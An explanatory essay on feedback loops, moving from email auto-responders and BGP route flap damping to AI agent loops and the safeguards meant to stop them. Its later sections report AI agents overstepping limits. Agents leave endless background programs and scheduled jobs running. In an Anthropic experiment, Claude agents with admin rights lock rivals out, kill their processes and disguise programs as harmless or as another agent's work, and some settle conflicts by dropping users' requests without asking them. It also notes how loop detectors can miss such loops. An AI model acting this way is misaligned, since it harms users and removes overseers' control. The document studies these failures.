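As a last defense, a responder should not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days. Moore recommends a default of seven days. If Ben's responder answers Ann and Ann's responder answers back, Ben's sends nothing more because it has already written to Ann that week. The exchange ends after two automatic messages.

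Mail servers use the empty return address too. A server that accepts a message and then cannot deliver it has to notify the sender. If the sender's address does not work either, the notice will also fail, which could lead to a notice about the notice. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing mail between servers (RFC 5321), prevents this by requiring an empty return address on every failure notice and forbidding servers to send a notice about any message whose return address is empty.

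### When one program omits the mark

Suppose Ben's responder is an old program that checks incoming mail for marks but does not mark its own replies. Its first reply looks as if Ben wrote it, so Ann's responder answers. Ben's program ignores that answer because it is marked, so the missing mark on Ben's reply adds only one message to the exchange.

If Ben's program also ignores marks, sends its replies to the "From" address and has no limit, only Ann's responder can end the exchange. Ben's program replies, Ann's responder replies, and Ben's program replies again. Ann's responder has reached its limit for Ben, so the loop stops after three automatic messages.

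A mark works only if one program adds it and the other checks for it. A program can limit its own replies without the other's help, but it has to recognize the sender. A help-desk program that used a new address for each reply would look like a new person each time. Moore also warns that return addresses are easy to forge, so an attacker can still make responders send unwanted mail to a third party.

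The mark shows only that a program sent the message, not that a loop exists, so a responder that obeys it will also refuse harmless exchanges with other programs. An earlier draft of the header from the IETF, which publishes internet standards, had a separate value for messages between applications, followed by a loop count that rose as the exchange continued. The recipient was expected to enforce a limit. Moore's version has no loop count.

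### Counting servers

Mail can also loop without any replies. If Ann forwards her mail to Ben's address and Ben forwards his to Ann's, one message can travel between the two accounts indefinitely. Every server that handles a message adds a "Received" line to its header. The number of these lines is the message's *hop count*, and a server can reject a message whose count is too high. This limit would not stop the two vacation responders, because each reply is a new message whose count starts from zero.

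Klensin calls the method effective "although rarely optimal" and recommends a limit of at least 100 lines. With a limit of 100, a looping message wastes only about a hundred transfers before a server rejects it. A low limit can block real mail. In *suspected mail loop* (2023), a discussion among administrators of the mail program Exim, one administrator had investigated a message that turned out to have legitimately passed through 29 servers. Another administrator's servers had a limit of 50, which is also the default in Postfix, a rival program.

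### Penalties for unstable routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighboring networks which blocks of addresses they can reach and by what path. A router withdraws a route when a connection fails and announces it again when the connection recovers. A faulty line can make a route disappear and return repeatedly, which engineers call *route flap*.

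In the early 1990s, a single faulty line could trigger updates to every core router on the internet, and processing them sometimes crashed routers. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998, RFC 2439) explains how this could become a feedback loop. When one router fails under the load, it creates more work for others, which may then fail too. Operators had already seen this turn into a lasting oscillation.

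With *route flap damping*, a router keeps a penalty score for each block of addresses that a neighbor announces. Each change to the route for that block adds to the penalty, which then halves over a fixed period. The router ignores the route when the penalty rises above one threshold and uses it again once the penalty falls below a lower one.

With a half-life of 15 minutes, the penalty after t minutes without further changes is

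penalty(t) = starting penalty × (1/2)^(t/15)

A penalty of 3,000 falls to 1,500 after 15 minutes and to 750 after 30. If the lower threshold is 750, the router ignores the route for 30 minutes.

Cisco routers used this half-life and lower threshold by default. They added 1,000 to a route's penalty for a withdrawal and 500 for a change of path, and ignored the route when its penalty passed 2,000. Three withdrawals two minutes apart would raise the penalty to 1,000, then 1,912, then 2,743, and the router would ignore the route for about 28 minutes. The longest it could ignore a route was an hour.

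Slow flapping can escape this rule. If a route disappears once every 15 minutes, with no other penalized changes, its penalty rises to 1,000, then 1,500, then 1,750 and so on. The penalty approaches 2,000 but never passes it, so the route can keep flapping indefinitely.

The penalty is meant to predict whether a route will remain unstable. Villamizar and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can predict this accurately, but thought a route's recent history was a good basis for an estimate. This assumes that the changes a router receives reflect how often the route really failed.

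### How one withdrawal becomes four changes

*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that this assumption can be wrong even when every router works correctly. In the paper's example, networks 1 to 5 all connect to each other, and network X connects only to network 5. Network 1 provides the route to a destination and withdraws it once.

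Network 5 loses its direct route through network 1, but its other neighbors had also offered it paths to the destination. All of those paths lead through network 1 as well. Network 5 can't safely assume that they have failed, because a network may withdraw a direct route and still allow an indirect one. It therefore tries the alternatives and announces each new choice to X until none are left:

| Message from network 5 to X | Added penalty | Total, ignoring decay |
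|---|---|---|
| New path: 5, 2, 1 | 500 | 500 |
| New path: 5, 2, 3, 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| New path: 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 500 | 1,500 |
| No route | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The search ends by itself after about a minute, but the penalty at X is already above Cisco's threshold. A penalty of 2,500 takes about 26 minutes to fall to 750. If Network 1 restored its route after two minutes, X would still be cut off for more than 20 minutes longer because it has no other connection. Operators' guidelines at the time recommended waiting for at least four flaps before ignoring a route, but X had received exactly four changes.

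Juniper routers had a higher threshold, 3,000, but they also added 1,000 when a route returned. In the example, the four messages would leave the route in use, but the announcement that it was working again would push the penalty over the threshold.

Mao and colleagues then simulated larger groups of fully connected networks, in which one network withdrew a route and announced it again 500 seconds later. In large enough groups, some networks outside the group waited up to an hour to regain the route. With damping off, they waited less than 30 seconds. When the networks were connected in a different layout, the effect almost disappeared once there were more than twelve networks. In a copy of a small part of the internet, damping suppressed the route in 11 of 50 runs.

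To see whether this could be common in practice, the researchers searched public routing records for runs of at least four announcements, each with a longer path than the last, followed by a withdrawal. One set of records contained 8,533 such runs on a single day in January 2002. Each could have triggered damping, but the records do not show how many did.

### Telling a search from a flap

A router cannot tell from the number of messages whether a line failed several times or its neighbor searched for another path after one failure, but the order of the routes helps distinguish the two. During a search, the neighbor moves from its preferred route to steadily less preferred ones and then stops, while a flapping route switches back and forth between better and worse.

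Mao and colleagues used this difference in a method called selective damping. Each router would include in its announcements how much it preferred the new route to the previous one, and the receiver would add a penalty only when the direction of change reversed. In simulations, routes recovered about as quickly as with damping switched off. When a route really did flap, the method needed at most eight more messages than ordinary damping to suppress it.

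Selective damping depends on senders adding the extra information, just as the automation mark in email does. Smith and Panigl (2006) reported in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* that neither network operators nor router makers had shown interest in it. Huston, Rossi and Armitage (2010), in *A Technique for Reducing BGP Update Announcements through Path Exploration Damping*, proposed a method that uses only the path itself. A router briefly holds back an update if the new path differs from the old one and is no shorter, because such updates are likely to be steps in a search.

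### Switching damping off, then raising the threshold

In their recommendations for RIPE, a forum of European network operators, Smith and Panigl cited a measurement in which one withdrawal had produced 41 routing events a few networks away. Routers had also become powerful enough to handle far more updates. They concluded that the "cure has become worse than the disease" and advised operators not to use damping.

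The original problem had not completely disappeared, however. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (RFC 7196), report a week of measurements in which 3 percent of address blocks caused 36 percent of the routing messages at one router. They wanted to suppress only the most unstable routes. Three of the thresholds they compared show the trade-off:

| Threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Reduction in messages | Blocks suppressed per 1 percent reduction |
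|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 47% | 924 |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 19% | 229 |
| 12,000 | 720 | 11% | 64 |

Raising the damping threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spared about 90 percent of the address blocks that would have been suppressed, but it also lost more than half of the reduction in messages. In their 2013 recommendations for RIPE, Bush, Pelsser and colleagues had already accepted this trade-off and called damping usable again with a threshold of at least 6,000. Pelsser and colleagues recommend at least 12,000 for cautious operators.

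A higher threshold works because a normal search usually ends before the penalty gets that high, while a faulty line keeps adding to it. The router cannot distinguish the two after a few changes, so it waits until a search is an unlikely explanation for them. In the meantime it passes on more unnecessary updates, which modern routers can handle. Pei, Massey and Zhang had found in simulations that damping worked as intended only when a route flapped persistently, and that it slowed recovery after a few flaps.

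Pelsser and colleagues also suggest a test mode in which a router calculates penalties without suppressing any routes. An operator could use it to find out, before anyone loses a connection, which working routes a threshold would cut off. A higher threshold also somewhat hinders a known attack in which someone fakes instability so that other networks will ignore a victim's routes.

Under the revised standard, router makers were supposed to keep their default settings, because changing them could disrupt networks that relied on them. Many operators never changed the defaults either. For *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) repeatedly announced and withdrew their own test routes and watched where the updates stopped arriving. They found that at least 9 percent of the networks they measured still used damping,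 most of them with the outdated defaults. In March 2026, randy (2026) cited the study on a mailing list for network operators when someone asked for evidence of how common damping was.

### Loop limits for AI agents

Email's automation mark would not help much between AI agents, because nearly every message would carry it. An agent that refused all automatic messages could not work with other agents. A loop count like the one in the early IETF draft would work better because it would let an exchange continue up to a limit. Each agent would have to add one to the count and include it in its next message. If an agent opened a new conversation, the count would restart at zero, as it does when a mail responder writes a reply.

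The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes an open standard for communication between independent AI agents, which may not be able to see how the others work. More than 150 organizations had adopted A2A by 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*.

Developers can add loop detection to A2A with separate software. Microsoft's *A2A Conversation Policy & Feedback Loop Prevention* is a tutorial for a toolkit that detects escalating exchanges between agents and interrupts them. A detector that looked only for escalation would miss a loop like Ann and Ben's.

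Looking for repetition has the opposite problem, as a reply in the LangChain forum thread *Loop prevention in Deep Agents with repeated tool calls* explains. LangChain is a software framework for building agents, and the thread is about one that keeps calling the same tool. One proposed rule would stop the agent the first time it repeated a call and got the same result. But an agent waiting for a job to finish may check the job's status every minute and get the same answer until it is done. The rule would treat this as a loop, much as the routers treated a search for a new path as a flap.

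The reply recommends limiting the total number of calls instead, in one turn or over a whole conversation. When an agent reaches LangChain's limit, the default response is milder than half an hour of silence, because the model receives an error message and can try something else.

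## Conversations between language models that do not end

Language-model agents sometimes describe a loop accurately while continuing to take part in it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports several examples from a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, software tools and messaging services. Each agent could freely run commands on its own virtual computer. Two of them, Ash and Flux, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and could talk to each other and to the researchers on the chat service Discord.

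### A relay that lasted nine days

The idea for the looping trials came from a false alarm. Two agents had been exchanging messages, and their owner, fearing an endless loop, shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to make the agents write more. The researchers then tried to create a real loop.

In the first trial, researchers asked Ash to check its files for recent changes until nothing had changed. Ash checked less and less often, and stopped after about three minutes. In the second trial, a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file and write the time of its latest check into that same file, so that every check would change the file. Ash handed the job to two background programs that would run forever, and reported that the setup was complete.

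The longest loop began when a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. It lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Each message prompted exactly one reply, so the loop gain was 1, as it was for Ann's and Ben's vacation responders. But the content kept developing. Ash and Flux started with a question about how agents coordinate, then designed a coordination protocol together and saved it as a reusable skill. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

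In the rest of the trial, the agents rarely acted on their own. OpenClaw is supposed to wake each agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but this often failed, and the agents usually asked a person for detailed instructions instead. In the relay, each agent's message prompted the other, so neither needed instructions from a person to keep going.

The conversation averaged about 280 tokens an hour and would have cost 60 cents in total at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Flux's scheduled job could matter more because it would keep running after the conversation ended.

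The relay is weak evidence that agents drift into endless conversations by themselves, since both were following an instruction with no end point. It is better evidence of a security problem, because the person who gave the instruction did not own the agents. An outsider could use the same method to spend an owner's money.

### Noticing without stopping

In another trial, a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux about their recent projects. Flux's own posts carried its user ID, and when Flux read them back, it treated them as messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public to compare with the copy's. This comparison could not have shown whether the copy existed, because a real copy would have had the same code. Flux could have learned more by checking whether it had sent all of the copy's messages itself.

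Ash was watching and correctly explained that Flux was mistaking its own messages for replies from "the other Flux". Ash did not intervene, although it was already in contact with Flux and could have passed the explanation on. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion without help and ended the conversation.

Ash also correctly identified problems with running endless background programs but did not stop the two it had already started. The researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, and Ash listed wasted resources, conflicts between programs and difficulty shutting them down. It then offered to build a version that could handle more files and left the existing programs running, although it had the access it needed to stop them.

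In a later case, Ash tried to stop responding but could not. It had published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them demanded one concession after another until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but answered again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. Shapira and colleagues argue that even an agent with perfect judgement would have failed without a mute function.

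Most of the pressure in that case came from people, but an agent without a mute function would have the same problem with an automated counterpart. One remedy is to let the agent choose not to reply. OpenClaw's documentation describes a reserved reply that delivers nothing to the user. This can end a loop, although the model still has to read each new message before declining to answer.

### Where long conversations settle

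Ash and Flux kept finding new things to discuss, but other pairs of models have settled into a fixed pattern. Researchers call such a pattern an *attractor*, a mathematical term for a set of states that a system approaches from many different starting points.

Anthropic reported an early example in 2025, when it let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarizes the pattern, known as "spiritual bliss". More than 90 percent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, with a very small vocabulary. The cause remains poorly understood. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone, which would mean a loop gain just above 1. If every message added 5 percent, the tone would be more than four times as strong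 after 30 messages.

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler collapse in conversations between the base versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, which predict text but have no training as assistants. Each conversation began with one sentence and ran for 25 turns, with one output from each model per turn. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models began repeating the same or similar text. One conversation started with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended in a list of local shops and offices that the writer liked to visit.

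This experiment made repetition hard to escape because each model received only the other's latest output, at most 50 tokens long. Neither could detect that a phrase had already come up several times. The result may not apply to agents that keep a record of the conversation.

Ko and Geiping tested assistants that could see the whole exchange. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, including school uniforms and medical marijuana. One side had to support a statement and the other had to oppose it. The two sides were copies of the same model in some debates and different models in others.

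Software converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar meanings had similar numbers. The researchers then subtracted the average for each topic to remove differences due only to the topic. The resulting numbers give each reply a position, and a model's end region is the set of positions of its final replies when it debates a copy of itself.

To see whether these regions were distinct, they calculated a score for each model:

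score = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endings / average squared distance of the model's own endings from their center

All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping concluded that the regions were separate. However, any two groups of points would pass this test, because the distance between endings includes the spread within each group. If two models both end half their debates at −1 on a line and half at +1, their regions are identical, but the score is 2.

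Other results give better support. Debates with the same opening diverged in ways that depended on the model, and selected debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated them. The pattern also appeared when neither side had an assigned position. Still, when the researchers grouped the endings by model, a standard clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1 was only 0.07, so the models have recognizable tendencies, but each model's debates end in a wide range of places.

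### How one model pulls another

When two different models debated, each usually ended somewhere between its own end region and its partner's. Ko and Geiping measure the pull on model A as

pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

Here a and b are the positions where models A and B end when each debates itself, and m is where A ends when it debates B. If a is 0, b is 10 and m is 3 on a line, the pull is 0.3. A pull of 0 means B did not move A toward b, and a pull of 1 means A moved all the way to b.

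Claude Haiku 4.5 was influenced least, with an average pull of 0.27. Nvidia's Nemotron averaged 0.59. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest value, 0.67, but it debated only one other model, so this may reflect its partner as much as the model itself. Influence was often unequal. When Haiku debated Nemotron, the pull on Nemotron was 0.54 higher than the pull on Haiku. Between Haiku and Qwen 3.5, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

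The transcripts show that the models picked up habits from each other. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more than they did with their own copies. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini drew each other into praise, and late in their debate about school uniforms they were mostly exchanging thanks and compliments. An agent's owner therefore cannot predict how a long conversation will develop by testing the agent only against a copy of itself.

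### When a model names the pattern

Late in a debate with a copy of itself about New Year's resolutions, Claude Haiku wrote that it needed "to gently interrupt this pattern". In a debate with Gemini Flash Lite about banning phones in schools, Haiku pointed out a repeating pattern in which Gemini stated a position, Haiku complicated it, Gemini absorbed the complication, and the discussion became more abstract. Gemini accepted this description, again absorbing what Haiku had written.

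A model can prolong a conversation by repeatedly commenting that it is going nowhere. In these debates, remarks about the conversation rose from about 7 percent of Haiku's argumentative moves in the first three turns to 48 percent in the last three. Haiku could not have ended the debates, however, because the experiment ran for a fixed number of turns.

Haiku's partners also picked up its phrases for closing a conversation. In a deployed system, these phrases only give the other model more text to answer unless a developer connects them to a command that ends the exchange. Most of the models in these debates were small, fast versions. Stronger models may recognize a pattern earlier, but they would also need such a command.

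### Finding missing limits in code

Developers can also search for possible loops before they deploy an agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an *infinite agentic loop* as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions, or keeps adding to the agent's stored data, without an effective limit. The actions can be calls to a model, a tool or another agent.

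In one example, a program calls a model again each time the model requests a web search. The program also adds each request to the conversation, so the model's input grows with each call. The loop ends if the model stops requesting searches, but nothing limits how many it can request. Another program prompts a model for a plan, discards any plan it cannot parse, and tries again without counting its attempts.

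The IAL-Scan tool translates code written for eight agent frameworks into a common format. It then maps which steps can lead to which others and looks for cycles that contain a costly action or enlarge the stored data. Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

A program can contain a limit and still run forever. Suppose an agent may take at most 10 turns on a task, but a second program restarts it whenever the result is unsatisfactory. Because the limit applies only to each attempt, the two programs can continue indefinitely. If the developer also allows only five attempts, the total cannot exceed 50 turns.

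Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 public projects for cycles and found 340 candidates, which a language model reduced to 74. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9 percent. The other six had an effective limit that was hard to recognize from the code.

| Missing limit | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejected output | 17 | 10 |
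| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations among several agents | 14 | 13 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the program | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

Retries and repeated tool calls account for almost half of the failures, and many of these involve only one agent and its tools. About a fifth are conversations among several agents.

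A confirmed failure means that the code has no effective limit. It does not mean that the program has ever looped endlessly, because a model that reliably stops calling tools would exit the loop each time. The share of affected projects, less than 1 percent, is not a good estimate of how common the fault is, because IAL-Scan reads only Python and missed seven failures that the researchers found when they reviewed warnings from two other methods. The language-model filter's results also varied, with two repeat runs finding 64 and 60 of the 68 failures.

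The scan deliberately excludes loops that can be recognized only from the meaning of what agents write, such as a discussion that makes no progress. It would probably also have missed the relay between Ash and Flux, because the instruction that created the loop was a chat message sent after deployment, and the path ran through Discord to an agent on a different computer.

### What turn limits and repetition checks catch

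Other safeguards work while an agent is running. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a check that compares each tool call with the previous one. At the third identical call in a row, the software adds a note telling the model to change its approach. It blocks the twentieth identical call and ends the agent's turn. Tools for waiting or checking on a job are exempt.

Any different call resets the count, so an agent that alternates between two calls never reaches three. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* covers this case by flagging two actions that alternate for six cycles. It also flags an action that produces the same result four times or an error three times, and an agent that sends three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.

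Both checks reset after new input from a user. This makes sense when the user is a person who may have changed the task. But if the software treats another agent's message as user input, every reply resets both checks, and two agents can keep exchanging messages without triggering either one.

OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* limits how many messages two bots can exchange within a moving window of time. This stops rapid exchanges but lets slower ones continue. At 280 tokens an hour, Ash and Flux may have sent only one or two messages an hour, so such a limit would probably not have stopped them.

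A limit on the total number of turns would have stopped them even at that pace. OpenClaw's internal messaging between agents allows at most five turns of replies by default, and a reserved reply can end the exchange sooner. Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication* advises developers to discard duplicate messages, limit how fast each bot can send, and set a maximum depth and a time limit for each pair.

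In a conversation between two agents, either agent's owner can set a turn limit without the other owner's cooperation, because the conversation ends as soon as one agent stops replying.

However, a limit of five turns would cut off a negotiation that needs eight. A turn limit also does not undo earlier actions, so a scheduled job like Flux's would keep running until someone deleted it.

Repetition checks miss a loop whose wording keeps changing. Ko and Geiping measured how much wording consecutive turns shared, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap settled between about 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models. For Claude and Grok, it rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2. An alarm set at 0.6 could catch two models exchanging nearly identical compliments, but it would miss Claude Haiku's comments on the conversation, which used different words each time.

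Comparing meanings instead of words can catch paraphrased repetition. Maiti and colleagues flagged a conversation when consecutive outputs stayed similar for three steps, and similarity of meaning gave a clearer signal than shared words. They chose the cutoffs using conversations they had already labeled by hand, so the method still needs to be tested on new ones.

Checking for similarity of meaning can also fail. In several of Ko and Geiping's comparisons, it stayed flat or fell as the debates went on, while the wording became more repetitive. The debates also kept drifting from their original topics, so they could lose their purpose without returning to the same point.

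The relay between Ash and Flux would be even harder to catch, because a monitor that looked for new results would have found a protocol and a new skill. Their owner had not asked for any of this work, so an agent could have recognized the problem only by comparing the conversation with its owner's instructions or asking the owner whether to continue.

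## Claude agents given conflicting tasks on one server

Ash and Flux did little damage because neither was trying to stop the other. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model were given incompatible instructions for the same program and began to sabotage each other. Almost every run with Mythos 5, the most cooperative model, ended in a truce, but in some of those runs two of the three users lost the work they had asked for.

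### Three versions of one program

Three copies of Claude each had a virtual computer and worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for agents that write code. A fourth computer ran a backend, the server side of an application, written in the programming language Python. Anthropic told one copy to move the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, and told none of them about the others. Anthropic tested six models, with 120 four-hour runs for each.

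Each of the three tasks required the same backend to end up in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Agents shut rivals out of the server, ran programs that kept stopping the rivals' processes, and disguised their own programs as harmless ones or as another agent's work. They could do this because they had administrator rights on the server.

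### How defense looked like attack

Suppose the Rust agent puts its version into service, which removes the Go agent's version. The Go agent doesn't know about any other agents, so it sees only that somebody has undone its work. It restores its version and adds a program to keep it in place. The Rust agent's version then disappears, and does so again after every repair. This looks like sabotage to the Rust agent, so it takes stronger countermeasures, which confirm the Go agent's suspicion.

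The first replacement triggers the loop, and each agent's mistaken belief about the other's intent sustains it. Conflicting instructions alone could keep the agents replacing each other's versions at a steady rate, which is a loop with a gain of 1. An agent that believes it is under attack has a reason to respond more forcefully than the other agent did, which pushes the gain above 1.

This fits Anthropic's observation that the sabotage became increasingly aggressive. But Anthropic does not report a version where the agents knew about each other from the start, so the experiment can't show how much of the escalation came from the misunderstanding and how much from the instructions.

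The belief also became partly true once the Go agent shut the Rust agent out, because it was then sabotaging the Rust agent's work, even if it only wanted to protect its own. More evidence of hostile acts therefore could not reveal the Go agent's motive. The replacement backend was a better clue, since an intruder would have little reason to write a working copy in another language.

Like Flux's scheduled job, a program that repeatedly stops a rival's processes keeps running after the agent that wrote it has changed its mind. To end the loop, an agent therefore had to remove the program it had installed.

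### Recognizing a colleague with different instructions

In the runs that ended well, the agents realized that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They had no chat channel, so they left messages in files and commit messages. Many apologized, removed their hostile programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and it had "behaved badly".

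Noticing the loop was not enough to produce a truce. A Mythos Preview agent foresaw "an infinite deploy war" that would make the server unusable, and realized that shutting the others out might harm real colleagues. It still considered shutting them out, because the alternative was an endless fight. An agent that recognizes a loop can decide to try to win quickly. To decide to negotiate, it also has to accept that the others' instructions may be as legitimate as its own.

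Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all three agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its 120 runs. Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary posted on the web forum LessWrong. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the earliest models in the test, settled about 60 percent of their runs by force, according to a Business Insider article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*.

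Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours, while dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did not settle. Quick settlements were not always peaceful, because a more capable agent could also shut out its rivals sooner.

The two Mythos models reached some of their truces only after one agent had won by force, locking the other out. The winner then reversed the lockout, and the agents agreed on a resolution. The 98 percent figure therefore measures how conflicts ended, and an agent may have used considerable force first. In those runs, the lockout had stopped the loop before the truce. Reversing it still mattered, because the winner gave up its advantage and risked restarting the fight.

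### Whether more capable models cooperate better

Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at ending such conflicts. It also makes the stronger claim that cooperation and capability are orthogonal, meaning independent. Its figures support the first claim better than the second, because the two earliest models did worst and Mythos 5 did best, as one would expect if cooperation improved with capability.

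The pattern breaks in the middle of the ranking. Sonnet 5 reached truces more often than Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and the LessWrong commentary cites the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as further evidence against a simple trend. But six models from one company are too few to separate the effect of capability from other differences in how Anthropic trained them.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026), a later study of agents that share a goal, also found no clear trend. It compared the safety of work by single agents and by teams on software projects and consulting proposals. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between single agents and teams on one task and the smallest on another. Teams did worse largely because each agent was less likely to check the whole system for safety problems and more likely to treat a problem as someone else's responsibility.

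### What a truce can cost the users

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict by measuring how well the application performed in each language and agreeing to keep the best version. The agent assigned to Rust proposed a measurable test partly because it expected Rust to win, and it reminded itself not to appear to be choosing the measure in its own favor. When Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned their users' instructions.

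*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, argues that this kind of truce fails the users who delegated the tasks. The agents dropped two users' requests through an agreement that the users had no part in. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game likewise avoided a price war at their customers' expense.

The three users' requests were incompatible, though, so no settlement could have satisfied all of them. A victory by force would also have left two of them without what they wanted. The objection's stronger point is about who made the choice. A user might have wanted TypeScript because the company's programmers already knew it, which a speed test would not measure.

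The agents that asked for a human avoided this problem. They stopped the damage and left the choice of language to people who could find out why each user wanted a particular one. Asking delays the migration, but in a four-hour conflict over a working backend, waiting would probably have done less harm than fighting. Anthropic reports that agents asked for a human in many of the successful runs and held contests in only several, but it counts both as truces, so the 98 percent figure does not measure how often the agents left the decision to a person.

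The blog post recommends controls that the agents cannot negotiate away. Ordinary agents would have no administrator rights, and software outside their control would halt the work and call a person if agents kept overwriting each other's work. Removing administrator rights would make lockouts much harder, but the halt would still be needed because agents could still overwrite each other's work.

The post also cautions against using the 98 percent figure to predict behavior in real deployments. Researchers created the conflict and gave the agents the permissions needed to escalate it, a combination that would be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic says a behavior it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but gives no details. All three agents in each run were copies of one Claude model, which might help them accept the same terms or lead them to escalate together. The results may not carry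 over to agents from different companies.

### Finding a conflict and repairing it

Two later tests isolate skills that the agents in Anthropic's experiment needed together. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether an agent can work out which of several conflicting reports is true and then repair the system. The benchmark has 600 tasks that involve operating a computer.

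In a typical case, another agent relying on old data reports that a new version of a service is working and urges sending customers to it, but a live dashboard shows the service is failing its health checks. The tested agent knows the reports conflict but not which one is right. It has to look at the dashboard, undo the update and finish properly, for example by releasing a *lock*, a marker that stops other agents from changing a file or system while one agent is working on it.

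Lai and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, GPT-6 Astra, completed 28.7 percent of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5 at about 25 percent. These scores are low partly because an agent must pass every required check to complete a task, and each task has five or six on average. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.8 percent of the individual checks.

Weaker models tended to believe misleading reports, while stronger ones looked at the images that showed the real state of the system. Even the strongest models often failed at closing actions, such as releasing a lock or handing the task over. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both failed more than 58 percent of these actions. An agent that forgets to release a lock could start a conflict like the one on Anthropic's server, because the next agent is blocked and cannot tell that the lock was left by mistake.

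The researchers also found a pass rate of 11.0 percent on tasks that required a repair and 28.1 percent on tasks that required only an investigation of the same kind of conflict. In control scenarios that never required a repair, tasks at the same points in the sequence had pass rates of 20.4 and 19.3 percent, so a task's position did not explain the difference.

Lai and colleagues conclude that resolving a conflict is much harder than detecting one. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from 20 scenarios, and an exact test gave a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A repair also adds steps that can go wrong, which lowers the chance of passing every check even if no single step is especially hard. The average share of checks passed differed by only 7.9 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

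Switching Claude Opus 5 from its low to its high reasoning setting raised its pass rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The same change lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate from 13.5 to 3.0 percent, because the model repeated itself until it ran out of steps.

The other agents in these tasks exist only as logs and saved messages, so they never respond to what the tested agent does. The benchmark therefore contains conflict but no feedback loop. A model could do well on it and still escalate against a live agent that countered its actions.

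### Agents with different users and one shared resource

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used live agents and milder conflicts. Each agent worked for a different user, and the users' requests competed for something limited but left room for compromise. Such situations already exist. In a November 2026 blog post about the study, Paliskara and colleagues mention a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add food to one group order.

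The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, it compared a team, in which every user had a separate agent, with one coordinator that served everyone. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing. In a typical scenario, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. The agents had to infer from their users' messages which jobs mattered most. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value, compared with 30 percent for a team with messages and 7 percent for a team without messages.

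The main problem was inaction, not escalation. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Jones's teams behaved similarly, with each agent leaving a problem to the others.

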